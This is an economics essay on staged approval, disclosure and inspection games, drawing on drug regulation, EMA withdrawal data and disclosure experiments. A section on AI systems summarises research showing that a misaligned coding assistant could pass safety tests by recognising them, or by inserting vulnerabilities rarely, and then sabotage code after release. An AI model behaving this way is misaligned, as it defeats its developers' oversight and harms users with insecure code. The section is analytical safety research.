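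Checking every time is often too expensive, so an agency may check at random. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a sender chooses in each period whether to deceive, and the DM chooses whether to trust him or pay for an inspection. Everyone can see whether she inspects, but she learns about a deception only by inspecting. If she catches one, the relationship ends. Some senders are always honest and some DMs always inspect, so each side builds a reputation.

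When both sides randomise, the chance of an inspection must make the sender indifferent between honesty and deception. In a simple benchmark, this chance is

(1 − δ)/δ,

where δ is the weight each side puts on the next period relative to the current one. A sender with δ = 0.9 needs an 11% chance of inspection, while a less patient one with δ = 0.8 needs 25%. The formula makes sense if a deceiver who is caught loses a future worth as much as deceiving successfully forever. But Lukyanov's benchmark also assumes that a sender gets that much after any period without an inspection. That is the most he could ever earn, so it leaves no room for a reward for proven honesty. The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb.

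The model predicts that inspections become rarer as the sender builds a record of honesty, and that relationships tend to end in clusters after bursts of inspection. Both predictions seem plausible. In the model, a period of probation can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. The DM randomises over whether to inspect the evidence, not over whether to approve what she has seen. The threat of probation or termination depends on future business, so it would do little to deter a firm that expects to apply only once.

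The agency would need a penalty for such a firm. In the random-audit model of *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), the less often the auditor checks, the larger the threatened penalty must be to keep people honest.

### A fake second report

Adding forgery to the two-report pump example shows whether random approval and withdrawal still occur. This calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. A type-1 firm still has one good report. If the agency asks for a second, the firm can now forge one for the same cost as a real report, c = 0.2. The forgery escapes detection with probability s, and the agency rejects the firm if it detects the forgery. Firms cannot forge the first report, and the agency never mistakes a real report for a fake. Examining any report, real or forged, costs the agency k = 0.1.

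A forgery is worth sV − c to the firm. If s is below 0.2, this value is negative, so type-1 firms do not respond when the agency asks for a second report, as before. The agency still approves 20% of firms after one report, and 21% of type-1 firms still try.

Once s is above 0.2, every type-1 firm that gets a request forges a report. As long as s is below 0.4, both sides still randomise. A type-1 firm is indifferent about trying if

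−c + aV + (1 − a)(sV − c) = 0,

which gives a = (0.4 − s)/(1.2 − s). At s = 0.3, the agency approves after one report with probability 0.11, because a firm with a chance of success at the second stage needs less of one at the first.

The agency is indifferent between approving and asking if

q f(1) [(1 − s)(−E_1) − k] = f(2) k.

At s = 0.3, asking a weak firm for a second report prevents a loss of 0.4 only 70% of the time, and the agency pays 0.1 to examine the forgery. This leaves a saving of 0.18, compared with 0.35 when weak firms fell silent. A request is therefore worthwhile only if there are more weak firms in the pool, and q rises to 0.03/(0.4 × 0.18) = 0.42.

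| Chance that a forgery escapes, s | Approval after one report | Type-1 firms that try | Weak firms licensed per 1,000 | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | 21% | 17 | 0.136 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 42% | 63 | 0.100 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100% | 180 | 0.013 |
| Above 0.53 | Rejects every firm unseen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change at 0.2 is abrupt. Just above it, 34% of type-1 firms try, and the value of the review drops from 0.136 to 0.114.

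At s = 0.4, a type-1 firm can expect to recover the cost of both reports even if the agency always asks for the second. Above that point, all type-1 firms apply, and they make up 400 of every 1,000 firms. With so many weak firms applying, the agency strictly prefers to ask for the second report every time, and neither side randomises any more. The fixed requirement of two reports still holds, as it did when reports cost firms nothing, but it no longer deters weak firms. At s = 0.45, more than a third of licences go to weak firms.

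The value of the review in this range is 0.085 − 0.16s, which reaches zero at s = 0.53. Above that value of s, the agency does best to reject everyone without reading anything. Strong firms then get nothing, whereas they would have earned 0.6 each from a review that always asked for both reports.

Allowing firms to forge the first report as well changes nothing if those forgeries escape detection as often as other forgeries. While both sides are randomising, a type-1 firm that shows a real first report only breaks even. A type-0 firm that forged one would pay the same cost and might be caught immediately, so it would lose on average. It would also lose at every higher value of s for which the agency still reads reports.

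The agency gains much more from commitment when firms can forge reports. At s = 0.3, a promise to ask every firm for two reports would keep all type-1 firms out, because they would be paying 0.4 for a 30% chance of a licence worth 1. This promise raises the agency's payoff from 0.100 to 0.145, and a promise to approve 11% of firms after one report raises it to 0.148. The best promise is therefore worth 0.048 more than no promise, compared with 0.015 more in the original example.

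At s = 0.45, a promise to ask for both reports is no longer enough to deter type-1 firms. But the agency could also promise to refuse one in nine firms that produce two apparently good reports. A type-1 firm's chance of a licence would then fall from 45% to 40%, and it would only break even by applying. If it stays away in that case, the value of the review rises from 0.013 to 0.118. Every firm the agency then refuses is strong, like the clean cars that fail when cheating is cheap. Without commitment, the agency would never refuse these firms, because it would know that their reports were real.

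A fine for detected forgery would be less wasteful. If the fine is F, a forgery is worth sV − c − (1 − s)F, so firms stop forging once F exceeds (sV − c)/(1 − s). At s = 0.3, a fine of about a seventh of the licence's value restores the original equilibrium, with its random approvals and withdrawals. At s = 0.45, the fine must be nearly half the licence's value, and at s = 0.6 it must equal the full value. Fines that large would be hard to defend if the agency sometimes mistook real reports for forgeries.

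## What drug applications and laboratory experiments show

If these models describe real reviews, applicants should tend to drop out after weak interim results, similar files should sometimes get different decisions, and reviewers should treat missing evidence as bad news. Drug companies do tend to drop out after weak interim results. People in experiments do become suspicious of missing or hand-picked evidence, though not suspicious enough. There is much less evidence on whether similar files get different decisions, because outsiders rarely know how similar two files are.

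### Which drugs go on to the next phase

A phase II trial tests a drug on a small group of patients. A phase III trial is larger, and the FDA relies mainly on phase III results when it decides whether to approve a drug. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, compared the two phases using 12,621 results from 4,977 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each result to a z-score, which is higher when there is stronger evidence that the drug and its comparison differ. A score above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

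In trials run by companies, 45.7% of phase II results were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. In trials run by universities and public bodies, the share was about 35% in both phases. The companies' share may be higher in phase III because they take only their promising drugs that far. They might also be hiding bad phase III results or tampering with the data.

To separate these explanations, Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols and looked for a later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. About 30% of the phase II results in their company sample came from trials that had one. Better results made continuing more likely, with each extra point on the z-score raising the odds by about 50% at the ten largest companies and about 30% at smaller ones.

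They then weighted each phase II result by the estimated chance that the company would continue to phase III. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 of 100 phase II results are significant, and that companies continue after 40% of the significant results and 20% of the others. That leaves 18 significant results and 11 others, so selection alone raises the significant share from 45% to 62%. If the share in phase III were higher than 62%, this selection would not explain the excess.

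| Companies | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Explained by selective continuation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 21.9 percentage points | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| All others | 25.8 percentage points | 7.4 | 18.4 |

For the largest companies, the unexplained part of the improvement is too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller companies more often continued after weak phase II results, so selection explains only 29% of their improvement. That share ranges from 19% to 44% under other definitions of a large company.

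Smaller companies' phase III results also jump in frequency at the significance threshold, which suggests that some of these companies left out results that fell short. But there is no pile-up just above the threshold, as there would be if companies often nudged results over the line. (One sponsor, Colgate Palmolive, reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. Adda and colleagues treated this as a reporting mistake and dropped them.)

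The 18.4 points are an indirect measure of hidden results. The method assumes that a drug's expected z-score is the same in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. A drug that works will usually score higher in a larger trial, which could account for some of the gap. But lucky phase II results tend not to repeat, and allowing for that would widen the gap. A result missing from the registry may still have reached the FDA.

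The evidence that companies stop after weak results is stronger, but it fits several theories. The firm in Henry and Ottaviani's model, which has no private information, also stops when its prospects become poor. The difference between large and small companies doesn't show which theory is right either. Adda and colleagues suggest that large companies are choosier because they have more alternative projects to fund. This fits the version of the pump example in which firms' costs differ and the weak firms that try are those with the least to lose. But a company with better uses for its money would be choosier even if it had no hope of misleading anyone.

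### When another firm gets bad news

Companies might also abandon drugs because they expect the regulator to be strict. This is hard to test, since a company that gives up after a regulatory decision might have given up anyway. Carpenter's *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium* avoids this problem by examining how companies react to bad news about another company's drug.

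He followed more than 15,000 drug projects from 1989 to 2003. When the FDA announced bad news about a drug, he measured the surprise by the fall in the developer's share price. Other companies could not have predicted the fall, so for them it was close to random. A 10% fall led them to abandon 3% to 4% more of their own projects during that month and the next than they otherwise would have.

The effect was larger when the bad news came from an advisory committee or was an FDA request for more data. Such requests are especially relevant to staged approval, because a request to one company may lead others to expect the same. Carpenter thinks the results broadly support his model with Ting. The results are good evidence that firms quit partly because of what they expect from the regulator, as all the models with costly applications require. But a firm facing a higher fixed threshold would also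 give up sooner, so the results are not evidence of random approval.

### Withdrawn applications in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union and recommends whether to authorise them. It has up to 210 days for each assessment, not counting the time a company takes to answer its questions. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the whole process, including the European Commission's final decision, took 421 days on average that year. A company that cannot answer the questions can withdraw before EMA gives an opinion.

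The table combines EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2025), which covers 2022, with EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2026), which covers the later years.

| Year | Positive first opinions | Negative first opinions | Withdrawn before a first opinion | Withdrawn after a first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 89 | 3 | 11 | Not given |
| 2023 | 76 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 2024 | 113 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 2025 | 102 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
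| January to June 2026 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Over the whole period, companies withdrew 53 applications before a first opinion, or about one in ten, while EMA gave 28 negative first opinions. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the failures. The rate of early withdrawal may be higher for new medicines, because copies of existing medicines, which made up about half of EMA's recommendations in 2025, are probably easier to get approved.

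EMA's annual figures for 2025 list 20 withdrawals, all described as coming before an opinion, but the monthly report suggests that 6 of them came after a first opinion. An earlier EMA overview, *Human medicines in 2025* (2026), lists 22 withdrawals.

In most of the 20 cases, the data were insufficient to support authorisation, as we would expect if weak applicants withdraw when the agency asks for more. But the companies may not have known their evidence was weak when they applied. In Honryo's game, a weak firm applies in the hope of approval before the agency discovers how little evidence it has. A company might instead believe its data are good enough and learn from EMA's questions that they are not. Either kind of company would withdraw at the same point and give the same reason.

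Companies that never apply leave no trace in these figures, although in Honryo's equilibrium most weak firms behave this way.

### Would we recognise random approval?

Suppose an outsider finds 100 applications with one good report each, and the agency approved 20 of them without asking for a second report. The two-report pump example predicts exactly this result. But those 20 reports may have been more convincing in ways the public record leaves out, or one reviewer in five may be lenient.

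Assigning files to reviewers at random would help with part of this problem. Each reviewer would get a similar mix of files, so large differences between their approval rates would have to come from the reviewers. Such differences would still be consistent with the theory, because under purification firms face a lottery when they don't know whether they will get a busy reviewer or a patient one.

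The same difficulty arises with applicants. Adda and colleagues assume that each company has reasons for continuing or stopping that outsiders can't see, so two companies with the same z-score may choose differently even though neither is indifferent. Their model represents these reasons as a probability of continuing, and the data would look the same if companies chose at random with that probability.

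EMA sometimes reverses a negative opinion after a company asks for a re-examination, but these reversals do not measure how much chance there was in the original decision, because companies choose which opinions to contest and argue their case again. From 2022 to June 2026, companies asked for 23 re-examinations, and EMA changed its opinion from negative to positive in 6 cases. One medicine, Rezurock, got a negative opinion in 2025 and a positive one in January 2026.

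The FDA's rejection letters, which it has published since 2025, have a related limitation. The agency can explain in a letter what it found wrong with an application, but to find evidence of random approval, a researcher would also need approved applications with the same weaknesses and would have to be confident that they weren't better in other ways.

A change in firms' costs would be a more promising way to distinguish the two explanations. In the two-report equilibrium, doubling those costs doubles the early approval rate without changing the number of weak applicants. If instead a fifth of reviewers are lenient by temperament and never react to what firms do, the early approval rate stays at 20%, and every weak firm stops applying because its chance of approval no longer justifies the cost.

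Changes in the agency's costs provide a second test. If examining a report becomes half as expensive, Honryo's theory predicts half as many weak applicants and the same early approval rate. If reviewers ignored firms' incentives, they would probably just ask for the second report more often.

A new fee that applied to some firms but not others could provide the necessary comparison. A researcher would still need to know which applicants were weak, including those that hid their bad results. Carpenter and Ting's FDA study had only indirect signs of this. The agency and the firms would also need time to adjust to the fee, and other conditions might change in the meantime.

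### Silence in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows what evidence each sender holds. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test unraveling, the prediction that nearly all senders will disclose what they know. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what she had learned. Senders disclosed good news but, contrary to the prediction, withheld bad news.

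Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers what they expected of each other. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. So senders seem to have hidden bad news because they understood that doing so worked.

Senders may also overestimate how suspicious receivers are. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that raised the number of facts a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders then disclosed more bad news, because they thought a receiver who saw only one fact would suspect the worst about the other. But receivers did not become more suspicious.

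### Choosing the best evidence

Silence is a minor problem when a sender has plenty of evidence to choose from. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Milgrom's game in which the receiver can see only some of the sender's evidence. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and it held balls marked with letters.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
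|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated how likely she thought it was that the urn was red. She did better on average if her guess was accurate, while the sender earned more the higher the guess was. Both knew N and K. The 414 students each played 30 rounds of one of six versions of the game, and the analysis uses the last 15.

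In the table, an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. A ball that the sender could have shown but didn't counts as a D. The last column compares receivers' guesses with the best guesses they could have made, given how senders behaved.

| Balls the sender could show | Share of these actually shown | Average grade shown | Grade predicted by theory | How much too high receivers guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
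| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 | 6.6 points |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 | 11.7 points |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 | 10.0 points |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 | 5.2 points |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 | 5.3 points |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 | 12.1 points |

Senders often kept quiet when they had no extra balls to choose from, but almost never when they had 10 or 50 balls. More than half of senders (56%) showed their best balls, exactly as the theory predicts, in at least four-fifths of the rounds analysed.

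A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best balls when the urn was red but often held them back when it was yellow. With 3 of 50 balls to show, 17% of senders fell into this group. They earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who followed the theory closely. Their honesty made senders' messages more informative than the theory predicted. In this version, the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess was 0.39 instead of 0.22.

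Receivers did take account of how much choice the sender had. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had only one ball, and at 64% if he had 50. The first guess is almost exactly right. The second is too high, since 50 draws from a yellow urn will include at least one A more than 99% of the time. If every sender showed his best ball, an A would leave the chance at about 50%. (The deception-averse senders made an A somewhat more informative than that.)

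Silence misled receivers about as much as selected evidence did. When the sender had only as many balls as he could show, receivers guessed about 10 points too high after silence in the one-ball version and 15 points too high in the three-ball version. When he showed everything, their guesses were 5 points too high in the one-ball version and, if anything, slightly too low in the three-ball version. Farina and colleagues suggest that some receivers take what they see at face value and draw no conclusion from what is missing.

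Compulsory disclosure would therefore help receivers only a little. It would change almost nothing when senders have many balls to choose from. In the one-ball version, Farina and colleagues' simulations showed that it would raise the correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's colour from 0.32 to 0.34 at best. Compulsory disclosure stops senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also stops senders who dislike deceiving from withholding good evidence that is misleading.

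### What trusting reviewers would do to staged approval

The agency in Honryo's model knows exactly how often weak firms apply, but the experiments suggest that a real reviewer might underestimate it. As a hypothetical calculation, suppose the agency in the two-report pump example believes that half as many type-1 firms apply as really do. It then starts asking for second reports only when 43% of type-1 firms apply, instead of 21%.

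The agency still approves 20% of firms after one report, but weak firms now get 34 licences per 1,000 applicants instead of 17, and the value of the review falls from 0.136 to 0.122. Excessive trust therefore lets in more weak firms in this example, but random approval and random withdrawal remain. Professional reviewers may make smaller mistakes than students, especially if they later learn how approved products turned out, though they seldom learn what happened to the products they refused.

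Receivers in the urn experiment could state any probability, so they had no reason to randomise. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) studied a game closer to licensing, in which a persuader chooses evidence to get a project approved. Some decision-makers faced a robot persuader instead of a person. Comparing the two groups can help show whether mistakes come from misjudging other people or from difficulty reasoning about selected evidence.

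A direct test of Honryo's theory would also need stages and costs. Senders would pay for each ball they showed and could quit at any point, while receivers would pay for each ball they asked to see and could approve early. The researcher could then raise the senders' costs and check whether receivers approved early more often while the same number of weak senders tried. Because the researcher would know every sender's full set of balls, hidden differences between the sets could not explain the result.

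## Which model fits a given staged approval

Which model fits a real procedure depends first on what the decision-maker can see. If applicants must register every test before it begins, she notices when a result is missing. Otherwise testing is hidden from her. It also matters whether applicants must file their results, since a duty to register tests doesn't include this. An applicant who must file every result can withhold only what he knows from other sources, such as an engineer's doubts about one of the pump's valves.

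The choice of model also depends on who bears the cost of another stage. An applicant has little reason to stop early if the next stage costs him nothing. In Honryo's game the DM's costs matter too, because she would always ask for another report if reading it were free. Carpenter and Ting's regulator randomises without such a cost, but she can only approve or refuse what a firm submits, not send it back for another trial.

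A published rule counts as commitment only if breaking it has consequences for the agency. An applicant who meets the standard will complain if the agency refuses him, but an applicant approved with one report too few won't, even though this is the breach that attracts weak applicants.

If the DM can neither audit a result nor repeat the test, she should expect forged reports as well as missing ones.

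Finally, approval may be reversible, though most of the models treat it as permanent. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) let learning continue after approval and allow the agency to remove a product that turns out badly.

In the table, withdrawal means that some applicants start and then give up. Applicants who never start do not count.

| The procedure | Random acceptance? | Early withdrawal? | Model |
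|---|---|---|---|
| DM knows how many tests exist, applicants can withhold results, each stage costs both sides, no binding rule | Yes | Yes | Honryo |
| The same, but a rule binds the DM to a fixed number of good reports | No | No | Honryo |
| The same, but a rule binds the DM to set odds of early approval | Yes | No | Honryo |
| All results public, applicant pays for tests and knows no more than the DM | No | Yes | Henry and Ottaviani |
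| All results public, applicant knows more than they show, no binding rule | Often | Yes | Carpenter and Ting |
| Tests hidden and costly, reports free to read | No | Yes | Felgenhauer and Schulte |
| Tests hidden and free until a deadline | No | No | Herresthal |
| Evidence free to show and to read, all shown at once | No | No | Glazer and Rubinstein |
| Applicants can fake a whole project, no binding rule | Yes, for early submissions | No | Boleslavsky and Taylor |
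| All results public, approval reversible | No | Yes, and removal later | Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani |

A review can also collapse if the DM expects too many weak applicants or forgeries. She then refuses everyone without looking at their evidence, so an outsider observes neither random acceptance nor withdrawal.

### Medicines

Drug companies have to disclose their trial results before approval and report side effects afterwards, so Henry and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the regulator sees what the company sees. If so, we should expect a company to withdraw when its prospects fall below a cut-off, and the regulator not to approve at random. The withdrawals at EMA fit this prediction. But some results may still go unreported, as the surplus of significant phase III results at smaller companies suggests, and a company may know things about its drug that no trial has measured.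 The more the company knows that the regulator doesn't, the better Carpenter and Ting's model fits, and the more random we should expect decisions on borderline drugs to be.

Conditional approval moves some of the learning to a later stage. The medicine goes on sale on incomplete data, and the company must supply the rest while patients are using it. To the thresholds for giving up and for approval in Henry and Ottaviani's model, Henry and colleagues add a third, z. The regulator removes an approved product if her belief q that it is good falls to z. (They call removal "withdrawal".)

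Suppose that a good pump is worth 1 to the agency for each year on the market, a bad one costs it 2, and q is 0.6. A permanent approval would lose 0.2 a year on average. If the agency can remove the pump, solving the model gives the best removal threshold as

z/(1 − z) = 2(R − 1)/R, where R = ½[1 + √(1 + 4r/μ)].

The 2 at the front is the ratio of the yearly loss to the yearly gain, and r is the discount rate. The speed of learning, μ, is the average yearly rise in the log-odds that the pump is good, if it is good. When r is three-quarters of μ, R is 1.5 and z is 0.4. Approving the pump now is then worth as much as a steady gain of 0.16 a year.

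The agency keeps the pump even when q is somewhat below two-thirds and it expects to lose money that year, because continued use may show that the pump is good. In the long run it removes every bad pump, but also the 44% of good ones that have a run of bad luck. If evidence arrived a little over a third as fast, the agency should remove the pump at q = 0.5, and approval would be worth only 0.07 a year. Early approval therefore depends on learning quickly from use. That is doubtful for drugs, since Henry and colleagues note that reports of side effects are patchy and observational data are notoriously unreliable.

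The company's incentives are a separate problem. In the model it earns the same from good and bad products, so without regulation it would sell at once and never stop. One remedy is to make it pay for harm. Suppose the company earns 0.5 a year from its pump, half of what a good pump is worth to society. Full compensation for a bad pump would be 2.5 a year, so the company would bear the whole social loss of 2. But it would get only half the benefit of a good pump, so it would give up at q = 0.57 instead of 0.4. Damages of 1.5 a year would correct this imbalance. But the company would then have only half of society's stake in the outcome and still pay the full cost of testing, so it would test too little and sell too early.

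An order to remove the product at the same threshold costs the firm less, so it is willing to test for longer. If the agency also controls approval, the firm still decides how long to keep testing. Henry and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When that share is small, the firm would test too much, and the agency should use damages to restrain it. When it is large, the agency should drop damages and set lenient standards for both approval and removal. Some governments moved in this direction for COVID-19 vaccines by promising manufacturers legal indemnity.

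US law does not follow this principle consistently. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court decided that FDA approval does not protect drug makers from state-law claims, although it had protected medical device makers from such claims a year earlier. Henry and colleagues place drugs among the products with large benefits for others, which would favour protection. However, claims against drug makers rarely succeed unless the company withheld information, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. The model assumes that nobody hides anything, so it is of little use for assessing damages that punish concealment.

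Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities, such as mergers, that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once they are under way. They work out when a regulator should commit to not reviewing the case again.

### AI systems as applicants

In the models so far, a firm tries to win approval for a product that has no strategy of its own. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) treat the AI system itself as the sender and its developer as the DM. They assume only that the system behaves as if it reasoned strategically. They use such games to check safety cases, structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

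In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it for 10,000 tasks only if it finds no insecure code. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it favours inserting vulnerabilities. If a misaligned assistant inserted them in a fixed 1% of tasks, passing all 1,000 tests would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that it was misaligned. But if the assistant can recognise tests, it can behave well in all of them, so passing is no evidence that it is aligned.

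Now suppose a misaligned assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, and gains only from vulnerabilities it inserts after release. Its best strategy is to insert a vulnerability in about one task in a thousand, which gets it through all the tests 37% of the time. An assistant that passes them all then still has a 27% chance of being misaligned, and if it is, it will insert about ten vulnerabilities after release. This result is fragile, because by the paper's formula, if each task done properly after release were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as a vulnerability, it would never insert one.

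More tests do not always help. If real tasks often contain a sign that they are real, the assistant can behave well until it sees one, and the company would catch nothing even with ten times as many tests. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as basic illustrations. The models include neither random acceptance nor withdrawal, because the company follows a fixed rule and the assistant loses nothing by being tested.

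In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), the sender is again a human, the provider of an AI model. He knows how his model behaves, while the regulator sees only its results on a finite sample. The provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence specifies how much he may earn, up to a cap R, for every possible set of results. The regulator wants a menu from which every compliant provider can expect to earn more than C and no non-compliant provider can. Non-compliant providers then stay out.

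The simplest licence charges a fee C and pays R if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. It keeps non-compliant providers out if their chance of passing is at most C/R. This limit corresponds to c/V in Honryo's game, the chance of success at which a weak applicant breaks even. One of the paper's experiments used a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, which would give a limit of 6% under the simplest licence. The experiment itself used a more elaborate licence. A bird classifier trained to rely less on image backgrounds reached the cap, while an ordinary classifier never earned back its fee.

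Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists only if the set of non-compliant result patterns is closed and convex. Convexity means that a provider can't mix two non-compliant models and get a compliant one. Suppose the regulator requires more than 70% accuracy on each of two tasks. One model scores 60% and 100%, and another scores 100% and 60%. Both fail, but a provider who answers each query with one of them at random scores 80% on both tasks. His expected earnings from any licence are the average of what he would earn with each model, so if he can't expect to recover the fee with either model, he can't with the mixture. The regulator must either exclude some providers who meet her requirement or change it, for example to a minimum weighted average of the two scores.

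The theory also assumes that the regulator can commit to the menu, and that providers know how their models will perform and care about expected profit. The sample must represent how the model behaves in use, and a sample from an assistant that recognises tests would not. If all this holds, weak providers never enter, so none withdraws partway. Acceptance can still look random, because a compliant provider may be unlucky with the sample.

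### Reviews inside and outside AI companies

A company may also review its own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to general release. Each step requires a safety review. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a board committee may oversee it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations about safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

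This procedure meets some of the assumptions behind random acceptance, since it has stages and both testing and reviewing take time. But the reviewers can in principle see every test, and one company bears all the costs. That makes the company closer to the single planner in Henry and Ottaviani's model, who has no reason to randomise, although a team may still want approval for its model more than the reviewers do. A company that decides for itself may also give too little weight to harm to outsiders, even when applicant and reviewer want the same thing. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Henry and colleagues cite an audit that found one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

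The published rules are not full commitment either, because the leaders who wrote them can change them or overrule the advisory group. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal it is working towards and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Outside reviewers can see a company's evidence without being free to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

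Assuming the worst about the redacted evidence, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, goes too far here because METR had seen the evidence and was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Disclosure could also harm Anthropic commercially. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. When disclosure would harm a company this much, it may withhold even good evidence, as in Verrecchia's model.

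Even so, the public doesn't always get a balanced selection. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". This shows that readers of the public version got too reassuring a picture, but not that Anthropic intended it. The case also doesn't test random acceptance, because METR wasn't deciding whether to approve anything.

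In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will know that something is missing but will have to guess why.

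These assessors may not learn of every test. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

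### What a designer can change

The most direct reform is to make applicants register their tests and file all the results. In Honryo's game, this would remove the private information that makes both sides randomise. Firms would still quit when their prospects became poor, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, and they might run fewer tests, as Dahm and his co-authors warn. For AI developers, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. An assessor who is always present can notice tests as they begin, including those the company might not mention to someone who arrived later.

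If the main worry is forgery, the designer can choose how often to audit. In the earlier example of a forged second report, where c = 0.2 and V = 1, suppose that an audit always exposes a fake and that the firm then pays a fine F. Forgery stops paying once the audit rate exceeds

(V − c)/(V + F).

Without a fine, the agency has to audit 80% of second reports. A fine equal to the value of the licence lowers this to 40%, and a fine three times as large lowers it to 20%. But audits would not end random approval, because stopping forgery only restores Honryo's original equilibrium.

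The right change to the cost of each stage depends on the model. In Honryo's equilibrium, only lowering the agency's cost deters weak applicants, but a user fee that pays for reviewers also raises the applicants' cost. Suppose a fee of 0.05 per report covers half of the agency's examination cost in the two-report example, so k falls to 0.05 and c rises to 0.25. Half as many type-1 firms try, and wrong approvals fall from 17 to 11 per 1,000 applicants. The agency gains as much as it would if k fell without a fee, but a strong firm's payoff drops from 0.64 to 0.56. When most of the agency's cost is delay, the fee works only if it pays for enough reviewers to speed up decisions.

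When all results are public and firms know no more than the agency, the same fee could do harm. It would make firms with good products quit sooner, and there would be no firms hiding weak products for it to deter. The refund on approval that Artola Velasco and colleagues propose suits that case better.

Publishing a rule achieves little unless outsiders can see when the agency breaks it. An agency that promises to require two good reports could publish how many it had seen before each approval, which would help make the promise credible enough to keep weak firms out. An AI company could publish every case in which its leaders overruled the safety group, or give the board committee a veto. Either step would make the company's rule harder to abandon under pressure, but neither would make a lax rule stricter.
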